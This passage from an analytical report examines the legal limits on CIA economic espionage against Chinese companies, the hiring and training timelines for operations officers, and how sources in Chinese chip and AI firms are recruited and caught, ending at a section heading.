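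The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* (2015) complained that leading commentators had mistaken this for a ban on collecting economic intelligence, and argued that no international legal norm forbids governments to collect it by cyber means. The two countries also set up a dialogue, due to meet twice a year, to review how well each answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Neither government seems to have formally renounced it, but it probably doesn't restrain them much.

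### Secrets from a human source

How the CIA gets a company's secret matters more under these rules than how sensitive the secret is.

| Rule | Intercepted email | File copied by hackers | File handed over by an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333 | Allows collection | Allows collection | Allows collection |
| Trade-secret clause of the 2022 order | Applies | Unclear | Does not apply |
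| US-China understanding of 2015 | Probably applies | Applies | Does not apply |

The 2022 order does not make clear whether it covers hacking. It takes its scope from the 2014 directive, which covered the collection of communications and information about communications, and a chip design stored on a server is not obviously a communication. Classified guidance may settle the question.

Many operations would combine these methods. For example, an employee might give a CIA officer a password, which the agency's hackers then use to copy files. The 2015 understanding would cover that if the intent was commercial. It probably wouldn't cover an employee who copied the same files to a memory stick and handed it over in person, though a lawyer could dispute the meaning of "cyber-enabled".

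The Economic Espionage Act makes it a federal crime to steal trade secrets, whether for a foreign power or to benefit anyone other than the owner (Congressional Research Service, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, 2024), but it exempts otherwise lawful activity by US government bodies. Executive Order 12333 doesn't prohibit taking trade secrets, so its rule against asking other people to do what the order prohibits doesn't stop the CIA from asking someone to take them.

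That leaves policy statements like Clapper's and any internal CIA rules that the public can't read. The agency may well have a classified regulation against commercial espionage through human sources. If so, the president could presumably have it changed without telling the public.

In May 2025, Axios attributed to Ellis the aim of helping US companies keep their technological lead. That aim is very close to the purpose that the 2022 order rules out for signals intelligence, though the part about helping companies is a paraphrase, not a quotation.

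His broader argument is a bigger problem for the traditional policy. The 2022 clause allows agencies to take trade secrets for national security but not for commercial advantage, so it depends on officials being able to tell the two apart. If the contest with China is mainly economic and the side with the better technology wins, an American chipmaker's lead is a matter of national security, and a government lawyer could defend almost any theft meant to help the chipmaker. Global Times's complaint that Washington keeps stretching the term "national security" is strongest on this point.

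### Three cases

If an engineer at a Chinese chip factory tells a CIA officer that 60% of the factory's AI chips work, the CIA can legally collect that figure and pass it to the Commerce Department officials who decide which chipmaking machines China may buy. The figure is economic intelligence because it concerns a foreign organization's capabilities and the officials need it for a policy decision. The NSA could probably intercept it too, because the export controls are meant to limit China's military power, which makes a national security purpose easy to show.

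The decision may still have large financial effects. If the officials tighten the controls, the Chinese factory will produce less and American chipmakers may gain customers, while American toolmakers lose a buyer. The traditional policy accepts this as long as helping the chipmakers was not the purpose. The case is harder to judge if the figure goes to officials designing a tariff to protect American chipmakers. Executive Order 12333 still allows the CIA to collect it, since a tariff is economic policy, but the 2022 order might not allow the NSA to do so.

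**A warning to an American company.** The same engineer mentions that the factory has files that plainly came from an American chip designer. The US government may legally tell the designer. Executive Order 12333 puts special emphasis on detecting foreign espionage and provides for sharing intelligence with private companies. Even under the stricter 2022 order, agencies may notify victims of crime and warn potential ones. *Cyber Espionage and the Theft of U.S. Intellectual Property and Technology* (Wortzel, 2013) cites former CIA director Robert Gates's view that intelligence agencies should limit their help for companies to this kind of protection.

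A warning about stolen files is worth money to the American company, but it protects something the company already owns. The difficulties are mostly practical. If, a week after the warning, the company fires the employee who leaked the files, Chinese counterintelligence will ask who at the factory knew about them, and the engineer who told the CIA may go to prison. To protect the engineer, the CIA might delay the warning or make it so vague that the company can't use it. The CIA also has to leave out any improvements the Chinese factory has made to the stolen design. The American company would want them, but sending them would be commercial espionage.

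**A chip recipe for an American manufacturer.** A recipe is the sequence of steps, temperatures, gases and timings that turns a blank wafer into working chips. The engineer copies it, and the CIA gives it to an American manufacturer that has fallen behind. Clapper denied that the United States does this. The NSA would have violated the 2022 order by intercepting the recipe for this purpose, and the United States would have broken its promise to China if American hackers had taken it. But because the engineer handed it over, no published rule forbade the CIA from collecting it, even for this purpose.

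Passing the recipe on is legally riskier than collecting it. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work unless the law authorizes the disclosure. An officer who secretly gave the recipe to a friend at the manufacturer could be prosecuted. A transfer ordered by the president would be harder to challenge, because Executive Order 12333 provides for sharing intelligence with companies "as directed by law or the President". The manufacturer would face more legal risk than the CIA, since the exemption in the Economic Espionage Act covers government bodies. The Justice Department would be very unlikely to prosecute a company for using what the government gave it, but the Chinese owner might sue.

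The answer could change if the manufacturer were the only trusted supplier of a chip for American missiles. Collecting the recipe might then count as protecting national security, and even the NSA might be allowed to do it. The trade-secret clause in the 2022 order is also about the purpose of collection. If the NSA intercepts the recipe to estimate the factory's yield, and another official decides two years later to give it to a company, the clause does not plainly forbid the transfer. The order is stricter about data that agencies intercept in bulk, which they may use only for six listed purposes, none of them commercial.

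### Whether the policy is self-serving

Goldsmith makes the critics' case in a comment on a US indictment. He writes that he would be "quite pleased" with a rule of espionage that served American interests and worked against Chinese ones, but that he has never seen an explanation of the American principle that would convince people outside the United States.

Their doubts are understandable. The rule permits the spying that the US government finds most useful and forbids the kind that would hurt American companies most if everybody did it. It also suits a country whose government owns few large companies. In China, giving information to a ministry can be nearly the same as giving it to a state-owned company. The best argument against the policy is that the permitted kind of spying can do more damage than the forbidden kind. If a Chinese factory's yield figure leads to tighter export controls,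 the factory could lose more than it would if an American competitor got its recipe, and its owners may not care why Americans wanted the figure.

In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage*, the privacy scholar Peter Swire offers a justification that does not depend on American interests. He argues that industrial espionage is a crime, distinct from intelligence surveillance, and that it discourages investment. Companies spend money on secrets while preparing to enter a market, and they have less reason to do so if competitors can steal the work. Many of those secrets later become published patents that everybody can learn from. A Chinese battery maker benefits from this principle as much as an American chip designer does, so it at least partly answers Goldsmith.

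Some evidence suggests that the harm is large. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines publicly disclosed cases of espionage against US companies from 1995 to 2024. Revenue and research spending at the targeted companies fell by about 40% within five years. Companies that spies targeted unsuccessfully had no such fall, which suggests that the theft caused the damage. Exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60% over a decade, but this is weaker evidence because a country's spies probably prefer industries in which its companies are already catching up. The disclosed cases may also be more damaging than average. Even half the estimated damage to companies would be a good reason for a rule against stealing secrets for competitors, though it would not show that stealing them for officials is acceptable.

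Critics also doubt that anyone can enforce the policy. Intent is hard to prove even in open court, and the evidence here would be secret. A president may also be able to depart from a published order without announcing it. In 2008 Senator Russ Feingold said the Bush administration apparently considered its warrantless wiretapping a tacit amendment of Executive Order 12333, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Executive Order on Intelligence Activities*. He and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed a ban on secret changes to published orders, but it did not become law.

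Rascoff (2015), a New York University law professor, is more optimistic. He argues that intelligence agencies can develop law-like rules without outsiders imposing and enforcing them. The Snowden leak gives this some support. Journalists published many embarrassing NSA documents, but none is known to show the agency giving a foreign company's secrets to an American competitor. But this is evidence about the NSA more than a decade ago, not about the CIA's human sources. American companies also had less to gain from Chinese secrets then. Chinese companies now lead in batteries, so American agencies will be more tempted to break the rule than when they adopted it.

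### Who checks

Executive Order 12333 requires the head of each agency to report to the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the president, any activities that may be unlawful or contrary to an executive order or presidential directive. If a human source supplied a recipe for commercial use, the CIA could argue that it had nothing to report, because no published order forbids this. The agency's lawyers and inspector general would also have no rule to apply, unless an internal one is stricter than the published orders.

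The 2022 order requires an additional check for signals intelligence but not for human sources. Before the director of national intelligence presents the government's intelligence priorities to the president, a civil liberties officer must assess whether any of them is likely to lead to forbidden collection, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The officer's position may be less secure than it was. The director's office dates from the period after the attacks of 2001, and critics say that Trump is dismantling much of what the intelligence agencies built then, according to *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026).

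A Chinese company that suspected a violation would have nowhere to complain. The 2022 order set up a special court to review complaints about signals intelligence, but only individuals can use it, only about their own personal data, and only if the US government has approved their country for the purpose.

Congress is the most important outside check on CIA spying. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones. The committees can summon officials to closed hearings and withhold money.

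Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Intelligence Online's *La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve du tsunami démocrate des midterms* (2026) predicts that they will question Ratcliffe about his record at the CIA, Iran, his influence in the White House and the politicization of intelligence. Spying on companies is not on that list. Democrats have no obvious reason to oppose it in general, since the CIA began to focus more on economic competition under Biden and they too want to know how good Chinese chips are. They may worry more that a president who can give stolen secrets to American companies could favor some companies over others.

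The trade-secret clause of the 2022 order covers only signals intelligence. Congress could extend it to all collection by writing it into the annual intelligence authorization act. Trump would have to sign the act, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. As a simpler step that doesn't need his consent, the intelligence committees could ask the CIA in a closed hearing whether, apart from warnings, it has given any American company information taken from a foreign one.

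## How the CIA hires and trains operations officers

Most of the operations officers who joined the CIA in 2026 probably won't recruit a source in a Chinese technology company before 2028, and some may need until 2032. The agency usually takes a year or more to hire an officer and another one or two years to train them. Teaching an officer Mandarin from scratch takes nearly two more years.

### From application to first post

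Applicants must be US citizens, at least 18 years old and willing to move to the Washington area, according to the CIA's *How We Hire*. Case officers also need a bachelor's degree in any subject, and the CIA prefers a grade average of at least 3.0 out of 4.

Around 2009, the CIA required applicants over 35 to get a waiver and applicants' spouses to be US citizens, according to its archived recruiting page, *Clandestine Service Trainee Program*. The current minimum requirements include neither condition. This could help the agency spy on Chinese technology companies, because a 42-year-old who has spent 15 years in chip factories no longer seems to need a waiver.

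An applicant sends in a résumé and waits for an invitation to apply for a particular job. A CIA recruiter told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that a telephone screening usually comes first, then an online test of general aptitude, then writing samples. Interviews follow and may include questions about current events. Applicants who do well receive a conditional offer.

The CIA asks applicants to keep quiet throughout the hiring process. In *Know What to Expect Before You Apply*, it tells them not to mention their application on social media or contact the agency from abroad. A recruit who has told everybody about the job will later have trouble passing as an ordinary diplomat or businesswoman.

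The slowest part of hiring is the security clearance. The applicant fills in a long form about past homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts, and investigators check the answers. Doctors and psychologists examine the applicant. In the polygraph interview, an examiner measures breathing, pulse and sweat while asking about crimes, drug use, lies on the form and spying for other countries. Polygraphs are unreliable. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

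The clearance process poses a particular problem for hiring officers to work on China. An applicant who grew up speaking Mandarin and has cousins in Shanghai has the language skills the CIA wants, but also the kind of foreign contacts that investigators spend the most time examining.

Published figures for how long this takes vary a lot:

- *Clearance only.* *Security Clearance Process*, a page on the US government's intelligence careers site, gives an average of 9 to 12 months. *Application Process*, on the same site, gives about 12 months for security and medical checks at the office of the director of national intelligence.
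- *Application to clearance at the CIA.* In 2022 the agency planned to go from 600 days to 180, according to Federal News Network's *CIA aims to decrease median hiring time ‘by orders of magnitude’*. (The official who promised "orders of magnitude" was optimistic, since 600 to 180 is a factor of about three.) The CIA's recruiting chief gave CBS News a more modest goal, "to get below 345 days".
- *Application to hiring at the director's office.* An official there said the average had fallen from 492 days to about 280, MeriTalk reported.
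- *Résumé to first day at the CIA.* *CIA Contractor Jobs*, a 2026 post on a job board for people with clearances, calls 12 to 24 months normal.

The CIA doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it reached 180 days. A reasonable guess is that the whole process takes one to two years, though the two-year figure comes from a job board, which is weak evidence.

New employees get a basic orientation to the agency before specialized training, according to the CIA's *Ask Molly* (2021). Recruits with at least three years of professional experience enter the Clandestine Service Trainee program, and those with less enter the Professional Trainee program. Both groups learn through classes, practical exercises and temporary assignments, though the number of assignments varies by program.

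The CIA publishes little about what it teaches. The CIA's *Directorate of Operations* says that some trainees must drive alone by day and night, cross uneven ground, work erratic hours and make decisions quickly. Presumably they practice checking whether anyone is following them.

The program for experienced recruits took 12 months around 2009. A later CIA job posting, copied to a military forum, lists basic training as one to two years long. Officers then take advanced training of unspecified length for their specialty, according to another CIA posting.

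The CIA doesn't say how long it spends on language training. The State Department's language school allows about 88 weeks for a diplomat to reach a professional level in Mandarin, and CIA officers are unlikely to learn much faster. Not every officer who works on China needs Mandarin, because many Chinese engineers speak English, but an officer who can't read a source's documents has to wait for someone who can.

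In 2021 the CIA gave its mission centers more control over officers' early assignments and language training, as Lillis reported in *After 20 years of anti-terror work, CIA gets back to spycraft basics*. Officers had been freer to move around since a few years after the 2001 attacks. The change should let the China Mission Center claim a promising recruit early and keep that person working on China. A former CIA station chief told Lillis that expertise in a region or issue takes ten years or more to develop.

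An officer's first post may be outside China. Burns was considering placing China specialists in countries where both the United States and China operate, and the CIA wanted to staff unpopular posts in places like West Africa, where China has invested heavily in infrastructure. Overseas tours usually last two to three years.

New officers may also have fewer embassies to work from. In May 2025 the Trump administration was considering closing 10 embassies and 17 consulates, according to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes. Susan Miller, a retired officer who had headed five CIA stations, said the closures would "really affect our ability to get cover". With fewer embassies, a larger class of officers would have to rely more on nonofficial cover or spend more time in Washington.

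### When the 2026 class could be running sources

The table shows timelines for two hypothetical recruits who started work in September 2026, when Ellis spoke. One already speaks Mandarin and moves through training quickly, while the other has to learn it from scratch. The time needed to recruit a first source is an assumption, because the CIA publishes no figure.

| Stage | Length | Fast recruit finishes | Slow recruit finishes |
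|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 12 to 24 months | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Basic training | 12 to 24 months | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| Mandarin | 0 to 20 months | September 2027 | May 2030 |
| Recruiting a first source | 6 to 24 months (assumed) | March 2028 | May 2032 |

The fast recruit takes two and a half years to go from résumé to first source, and the slow one takes more than seven and a half. Advanced training would add to both. The slow case is plausible, since the September 11 commission estimated that a recruit needed five to seven years of training, language study and experience to reach full performance.

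Two things could make the class useful sooner. Recruits who joined at the start of the fiscal year, in October 2025, are 11 months ahead of these dates. New officers can also take over a departing officer's sources, which happens regularly because tours are short. An officer from the 2026 class could therefore be meeting an existing source in late 2027, or somewhat earlier. The new officers will help keep any good sources the CIA already has in Chinese chip companies, but if it has few, the class won't change that for years.

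The hiring times also make it harder to tell who deserves credit for the record class. A recruit who started in September 2026 probably applied between September 2024 and September 2025, so part of the class may have applied while Burns was still director. Anyone who applied because of Ellis's speech will probably start between late 2027 and late 2028.

### Earlier hiring surges

The CIA almost never publishes the size of a training class, but the September 11 commission reported that only 25 trainees became clandestine officers in 1995. That was the low point after the Cold War, and hiring was already recovering before the 2001 attacks.

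The commission recommended rebuilding the CIA's human spying, and George W. Bush cited its advice in his *Memorandum on Strengthening Central Intelligence Agency Capabilities* of 18 November 2004. He ordered the CIA to increase the number of "fully qualified officers in the Directorate of Operations by 50 percent" as soon as feasible, and the number of analysts by the same proportion (Federation of American Scientists, 2004).

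The increase astonished intelligence officials. Several said the CIA had not planned to grow so fast since its founding after World War II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Wants to Bolster CIA but Doesn’t Offer Specifics*. Bush's order set no timetable and did not say whether the White House would ask Congress for the money. He gave the CIA director, Porter Goss, 90 days to draw up a timetable and a budget, Dawn's *Bush tells CIA to hire more spies* (2004) reported.

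Rediff (2004) unofficially put the directorate's strength at around 4,500; the actual number is secret. If that estimate was right, Bush wanted 2,250 more officers. Adding them over five years would have taken 450 extra recruits a year, plus replacements for officers who left. If 5% left each year, the CIA would have needed about 675 recruits in the first year. It may never have hired that many, but classes in the mid-2000s probably had hundreds of recruits.

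Ellis's 20-year comparison leaves out the first years of this expansion, so the 2026 class could be larger than every class since 2007 and still be much smaller than the 2005 class.

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in March that the CIA would probably recruit and send out more officers in 2026 than in any of the previous 25 years, according to Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026). That period includes the whole post-2001 expansion. His forecast may refer to total hiring, not just operations officers, because the CIA calls all its employees officers. Cotton can see the classified figures, so his statement is useful evidence that hiring is unusually high. But he also supports Ratcliffe's reforms and wants more money for the agencies, so he had reason to choose a flattering comparison.

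More recent comparisons are hard to make. The Washington Times (2020) called 2019 the CIA's best recruiting year in a decade, but apparently for the agency as a whole. If operations hiring was also high that year, the 2026 class surpassed a strong year and not only weak ones.

Faster processing of applications can also produce a record class. Suppose an agency accepts the same number of applicants every month but cuts its processing time from 20 months to 6 over one year. People who applied over a 26-month period will all start work that year, more than doubling the class, and the next class will return to normal size. In 2022, the CIA planned a cut of about this size. There's no sign that it happened in 2026 in particular, but a single large class is weaker evidence of lasting growth than two or three in a row.

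The experience of officers hired after 2001 is a better reason for caution. Counterterrorism became part of almost every officer's career, according to Lillis, and many worked from armored convoys in countries whose languages they barely spoke. Some critics think this left the agency worse at traditional spying. The war with Iran or the campaign against drug cartels could absorb the 2026 class in the same way.

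### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025, the year before the record class, the CIA offered its entire staff a buyout of eight months of pay and benefits if they resigned. Critics worried that the people with the best prospects elsewhere, such as Mandarin speakers and technology experts, would be the most likely to accept, according to SOFX's *CIA Hiring List Sent to White House Labeled “Disastrous National Security Development”* (2025). Ratcliffe said the changes would give "rising leaders" opportunities and bring the agency new energy.

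The same month, the CIA sent an unclassified email listing the first name and last initial of everyone it had hired in the previous two years, to comply with an order from Trump to shrink the federal workforce. SOFX, summarizing the New York Times, says the email went to the White House, while the Washington Post says it went to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

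The name "Wei C." isn't enough to identify someone, but a foreign intelligence service could look for a Wei C. who studied engineering, moved to Washington in 2023 and stopped posting about work. Chinese hackers also stole the clearance files of millions of Americans from the Office of Personnel Management about ten years earlier, and some of the CIA's recruits had probably applied for clearances before, for example in the military.

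No public evidence shows that China obtained the list, but the CIA had to consider the possibility because many of the people on it had joined as part of Burns's effort on China. Former officials told the Post that the email might have blown the cover of dozens of young officers. One said that many of the new employees had their assignments put on hold and that the leak affected "the entire junior officer cadre".

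The CIA also dismissed some recent hires. In *Okay, here is the truth*, a social media post praising Ratcliffe, Seruga (2026) describes managers summoning employees with less than two years' service to off-site locations, taking their security credentials and dismissing many of them. The post is a poor source for details and doesn't give the number dismissed.

In May 2025 the administration told Congress that it planned to cut about 1,200 CIA jobs over several years, mainly by hiring fewer people, according to a Washington Post report cited in Samaa TV's *CIA to axe 1,200 jobs amid sweeping federal workforce overhaul*. The Blaze's *CIA to cut 1000 jobs as Trump admin targets spy agency bloat* adds that early retirements and resignations would contribute to the cut, and gives an unofficial estimate of 22,000 staff. If both numbers are right, the cut is about 5% of the workforce.

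The record class may therefore partly replace officers the CIA dismissed or kept at home. If the CIA dismissed 100 new officers in 2025, kept another 50 at home because of the email and hired 150 extra people in 2026, it would have the same number of young officers available for foreign posts as before.

### More operations officers in a smaller agency

The CIA can shrink while enlarging its operations class if other parts of the agency hire less. In an invented example, an agency of 22,000 normally loses 1,100 people a year and hires 1,100, including 200 for operations. To shed 1,200 jobs over four years, it cuts its hiring to 800 a year. If 400 of those recruits go to operations, the operations class doubles, and the other directorates get 400 recruits a year instead of 900. Any real plan of this kind would also reduce hiring outside operations.

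Analysts seem to be among those losing out as the CIA strengthens operations. Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (2026) reports that Ratcliffe is favouring operations over analysis and that analysts have noticed the reversal of priorities. It presents Latin America, not China, as the main focus of this more aggressive CIA. The claim fits Cotton's wish for more "collectors", but there are no published staff figures to test it against. Bush's 2004 order avoided this trade-off by increasing the number of both analysts and operations officers.

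Ratcliffe has a good reason to want more operations officers. He told the Senate in January 2025 that human intelligence collection "isn't where it needs to be". A former official told the Post that the number of new sources the CIA recruited had fallen by a double-digit percentage since 2019. Cameras, phone tracking and facial recognition also mean that each source now takes more people and money to run. Part of the larger class may only offset this extra work. If a source who once needed three officers now needs five, the CIA could add many officers and still run the same number of sources.

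Having too few analysts would still be a mistake, especially for technology. A report that a Chinese factory has doubled its output is of little use until someone compares it with equipment imports, memory supplies and other sources' reports. Cotton said that the CIA produced 25% more foreign intelligence reports in 2025. With fewer analysts, each would have much more to read. AI "coworkers" could do some of the sorting and summarizing, and they will probably get better at the comparisons too. The CIA would then need fewer analysts, but it should make sure the tools work before it cuts analysts' jobs.

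### What a technical background is good for

At his confirmation hearing, Ratcliffe (2025) called technology "both a tool and a target" for the CIA. Officers who understand technology are better at questioning sources and getting to know them.

Suppose that a source at a Chinese AI company says it trained a new model in one month on 2,000 chips. The model uses 500 billion weights at a time, and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight per token:

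6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁵ calculations

A good AI chip might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. In a month, 2,000 of them would do about 2 × 10²⁴, so the training run would take about 29 months. The source may have left out most of the chips, confused a final stage of training with the whole run, or made the story up. If the story is true, it would mean a breakthrough in efficiency that the White House would want to know about.

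It helps a great deal if the officer notices the problem during the meeting and asks how many chips the company has in other buildings. An analyst at headquarters could do the same arithmetic a week later, but the officer may not see the source again for six months. Officers also need to notice when a source is repeating something from a trade magazine that he thinks the CIA will pay for.

An engineer is also more likely to enjoy a second conversation with an officer who understands the work, and will quickly see through one who poses as a chip consultant but can't explain what etching is.

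Ellis was right not to require a science degree, though he said a technical background "sure helps make things easier". A degree covers one field, and studying biology doesn't teach an officer about lithography. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. An officer who graduated in computer science in 2016 learned almost nothing in class about today's language models. Officers must also persuade frightened people to take serious risks, a skill many excellent engineers lack. The CIA's head of operations said on the agency's podcast that officers should be "experts at human beings".

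He also called espionage a team sport. Targeting officers study data to find people worth approaching, and collection management officers work out what to ask and check the answers. A historian with a good list of questions from an engineer can do much of what the engineer would do. The list helps less when a source says something unexpected, so it would make sense to assign technical recruits to the hardest technical cases and others to the rest.

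The CIA's recruiting material shows little of the shift that Ellis described. *Careers in the Directorate of Operations* (2026) lists 14 qualities the directorate looks for, including curiosity, stress tolerance and time management, and none is technical. A separate posting for operational careers lists no preferred field of study. Around 2009, the agency named some preferred degrees, including physical science and nuclear, biological and chemical engineering, which suited the search for weapons of mass destruction.

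### Competing with AI companies for staff

The CIA offered $72,254 to $109,975 a year for operational careers, according to its *Operational Careers Job in Washington, DC* (2025). Ma reports, using Revelio Labs data, that AI companies pay most of their counterintelligence staff $200,000 to $500,000.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the CIA figures are for beginners and the companies mostly want experienced people. Even with experience, though, pay on the ordinary federal scale stops just under $200,000, about where the companies' range begins. CIA starting pay has also risen more slowly than prices. The top of the range for new trainees was $79,280 around 2009 and had risen by about 39% by 2025, while consumer prices rose by about half.

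The CIA has offered paramilitary officers a hiring bonus of up to 25% of base pay, according to CIA's *Paramilitary Operations Officer*. Around 2017, it also offered a language bonus to all recruits in the directorate, according to CIA's *Careers & Internships*. The same page described salary offers as non-negotiable. A 25% hiring bonus on a $100,000 salary is $25,000, while an AI company pays at least $100,000 more than the CIA every year.

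| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2025 | Hires in 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not reported | 16 |

The three companies hired 71 people in 2026, some presumably from the FBI, the military or other companies. The CIA can spare a few dozen people out of thousands, but it would have more trouble if they included many of its experts on Chinese intelligence. The companies want the same veterans who could train and supervise the record class. "Demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience," a security executive told Reuters, according to Ma. David Cohen, who helped turn the CIA toward China as deputy director, joined an advisory council at Anthropic in 2025.

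An officer who makes such a move can still serve the US government's interests, for example by stopping the theft of an American company's model weights. But the CIA doesn't get the sources that the officer would have recruited in China.

For the 2026 class, the competition will probably matter most around 2031. Case officers sign up for a five-year term, so the recruits who started in September 2026 will finish in September 2031. By then the slow recruit in the timetable above would speak Mandarin, know a lot about Chinese technology companies and still be eight months away from recruiting a first source. An AI company could offer to double that officer's salary.

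The CIA will always struggle to match private-sector pay, but it can offer work that is illegal anywhere else, and some people will stay for that. It could also bring in more experienced engineers for short periods, and in 2022 it already had a 6-to-12-month fellowship for technology workers. But for fellows who don't already have clearances, the background check may take longer than the fellowship itself.

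## How sources inside Chinese companies are recruited, and how China catches them

Between 2010 and 2012, China jailed or killed most of the CIA's sources in the country, many of them officials. It is probably easier for an American to meet an engineer at a chip or AI company than an official, but the Ministry of State Security is now much more likely to find out about the meeting.

### The recruitment cycle

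Intelligence officers usually describe recruitment as a cycle of six stages:

1. *Spotting.* The officer looks for someone who has the information or could get it.
2. *Assessing.* The officer works out what the person knows and wants, and whether the whole thing is a trap.
3. *Developing.* The two get to know each other, often over months of meals and small favors.
4. *Recruiting.* The officer asks for secrets and offers something in return.
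5. *Handling.* The officer tells the source what the CIA needs, collects and pays for it, and keeps checking that it is true.
6. *Ending.* The source loses access, gets scared or turns out to be lying, and the CIA breaks off contact or helps the source leave the country.

The CIA doesn't publish its recent Chinese cases, but China's Ministry of State Security publishes some to warn people. In August 2023 it described the case of a man named Zeng, whose employer, a Chinese arms-industry company, had sent him to Italy to study. By the ministry's account, an American embassy official called Seth took him to dinners, on outings and to the opera. Once Zeng depended on him, Seth revealed that he worked for the CIA and offered a large sum and help moving Zeng's family to the United States. Zeng signed an agreement, received training, went home and met CIA officers in China several times before the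 ministry caught him.

The CIA has not confirmed any of this, and the ministry had reason to make Seth look manipulative. But the story closely follows the usual stages of a recruitment. The setting also makes sense, because a Chinese engineer might befriend an American diplomat in Rome without attracting the attention he would in Shanghai.

Potential sources drop out at every stage of recruitment. Suppose an officer studies 100 engineers, meets 20, befriends five and asks two to spy, and one agrees. Twice as many officers might recruit twice as many engineers, but they would also have 40 first meetings instead of 20, and any of those engineers could report the conversation. A record class of officers therefore gives the CIA more sources, but it also gives Chinese counterintelligence more to find.

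Some of the best sources skip the early stages by volunteering. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, approached a CIA officer at a Moscow gas station in 1977. The CIA turned him away for more than a year because it feared a trap by the KGB, the Soviet security service. After it accepted him, he photographed thousands of pages of secret documents on Soviet radars and aircraft. He hated the Soviet system, which had persecuted his wife's parents, and he wanted to be well paid, partly as proof that the CIA took him seriously. A former CIA trainee betrayed him, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1986.

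Tolkachev had access to the documents because he needed them for his work, though he was never senior. The CIA would want the same kind of access in a Chinese chip factory.

### What sources want

Officers often sum up sources' motives as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* gives nearly the same list for the CIA's Soviet sources, but notes that the weaknesses that made these people willing to spy often kept them from rising high enough to reach the best secrets. Money was also of little use to them, because a Soviet official couldn't explain where it came from.

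In the 2000s, corrupt Chinese officials had plenty of unexplained money and could use it to buy promotion. Former officials told Foreign Policy that the CIA secretly paid its sources' "promotion fees", the bribes an official needed to rise, which sometimes ran into the millions of dollars. Sources who were promoted saw better secrets. The CIA also paid for some sources' children to attend foreign universities. A senior officer in a hostile intelligence service could make a million dollars a year by working for the CIA.

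Once Chinese investigators discovered the payments, party leaders had a security reason to fight corruption as well as a political one. Xi Jinping's campaign, which began in late 2012, led to the prosecution of hundreds of thousands of officials. The campaign must have made paying for promotions much riskier. It has also frightened and embittered many officials, some of whom may be willing to talk.

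The CIA can't easily repeat the method in a company, because chip factories don't normally sell jobs such as chief process engineer. It could perhaps advance a source's career by supplying good technical ideas, but those ideas would also help the Chinese factory. Money may also be less persuasive, since some leading AI researchers in China already earn very large salaries, and a foreign company could legally offer them more. The CIA can still offer things an employer can't, such as a new life for the whole family or revenge on a hated boss.

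In March 2025, the ministry publicized the case of a man named Liu, a former assistant engineer at a research institute. Liu felt that his employer had treated him unfairly, and he copied secret files before he resigned. He later fell into debt after losing money on investments and offered the files to a foreign intelligence service, which paid him little and then cut him off. He traveled to several countries looking for other buyers, and a Chinese court sentenced him to death. The ministry did not name the services involved. If the ministry's account is accurate, Liu was easy to recruit but a poor source, because he could supply only the files he had already copied.

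### Engineers and officials

An engineer's information covers less than an official's but is usually more accurate. An official at an industry ministry may get reports from 20 chip factories, all written by managers who want subsidies, while an engineer at one of those factories has its test data. Officials usually gain access to more secrets as they are promoted, but an engineer's knowledge of a production process may be out of date in two years, or after a change of job.

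Few people know a company's most valuable secrets, which makes a leaker easier to find. A report might go to 400 officials, while perhaps only 12 people at an AI company know how many chips were used to train an unreleased model. If that number turns up in Washington, investigators have 12 suspects instead of 400. Technology companies also tend to record who opens which file, so an engineer who starts reading about other teams' projects may stand out.

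The CIA has long preferred to meet Chinese sources outside China. A former official, describing how CIA activity followed Chinese investment around the world, told Foreign Policy, "We can't get to them in Beijing, but can in Djibouti." Engineers go abroad for conferences, training and visits to suppliers, and have traditionally traveled more freely than Chinese officials, who usually need permission for a foreign trip. A network engineer might well be in Djibouti, though a chip engineer is more likely to visit Japan or Germany.

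This advantage is shrinking in AI. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid trips to the United States, and The Information reported that the parent company of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was holding some employees' passports. Neither report described an industry-wide ban. The measures may be partly meant to stop foreign companies from hiring the researchers, but they also keep the researchers away from the CIA.

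The CIA may be able to recruit a Chinese company's customers, suppliers or bankers instead of its employees. US officials suspect that the Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed who had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. Ma reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years. Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe that the company's secrets leaked. If the suspicion is right, Chinese intelligence reached the chief executive of an American chip company through a customer. The CIA could try the same approach with a Chinese chipmaker, since many of its customers, suppliers and bankers travel more freely than its engineers do.

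### The CIA's videos

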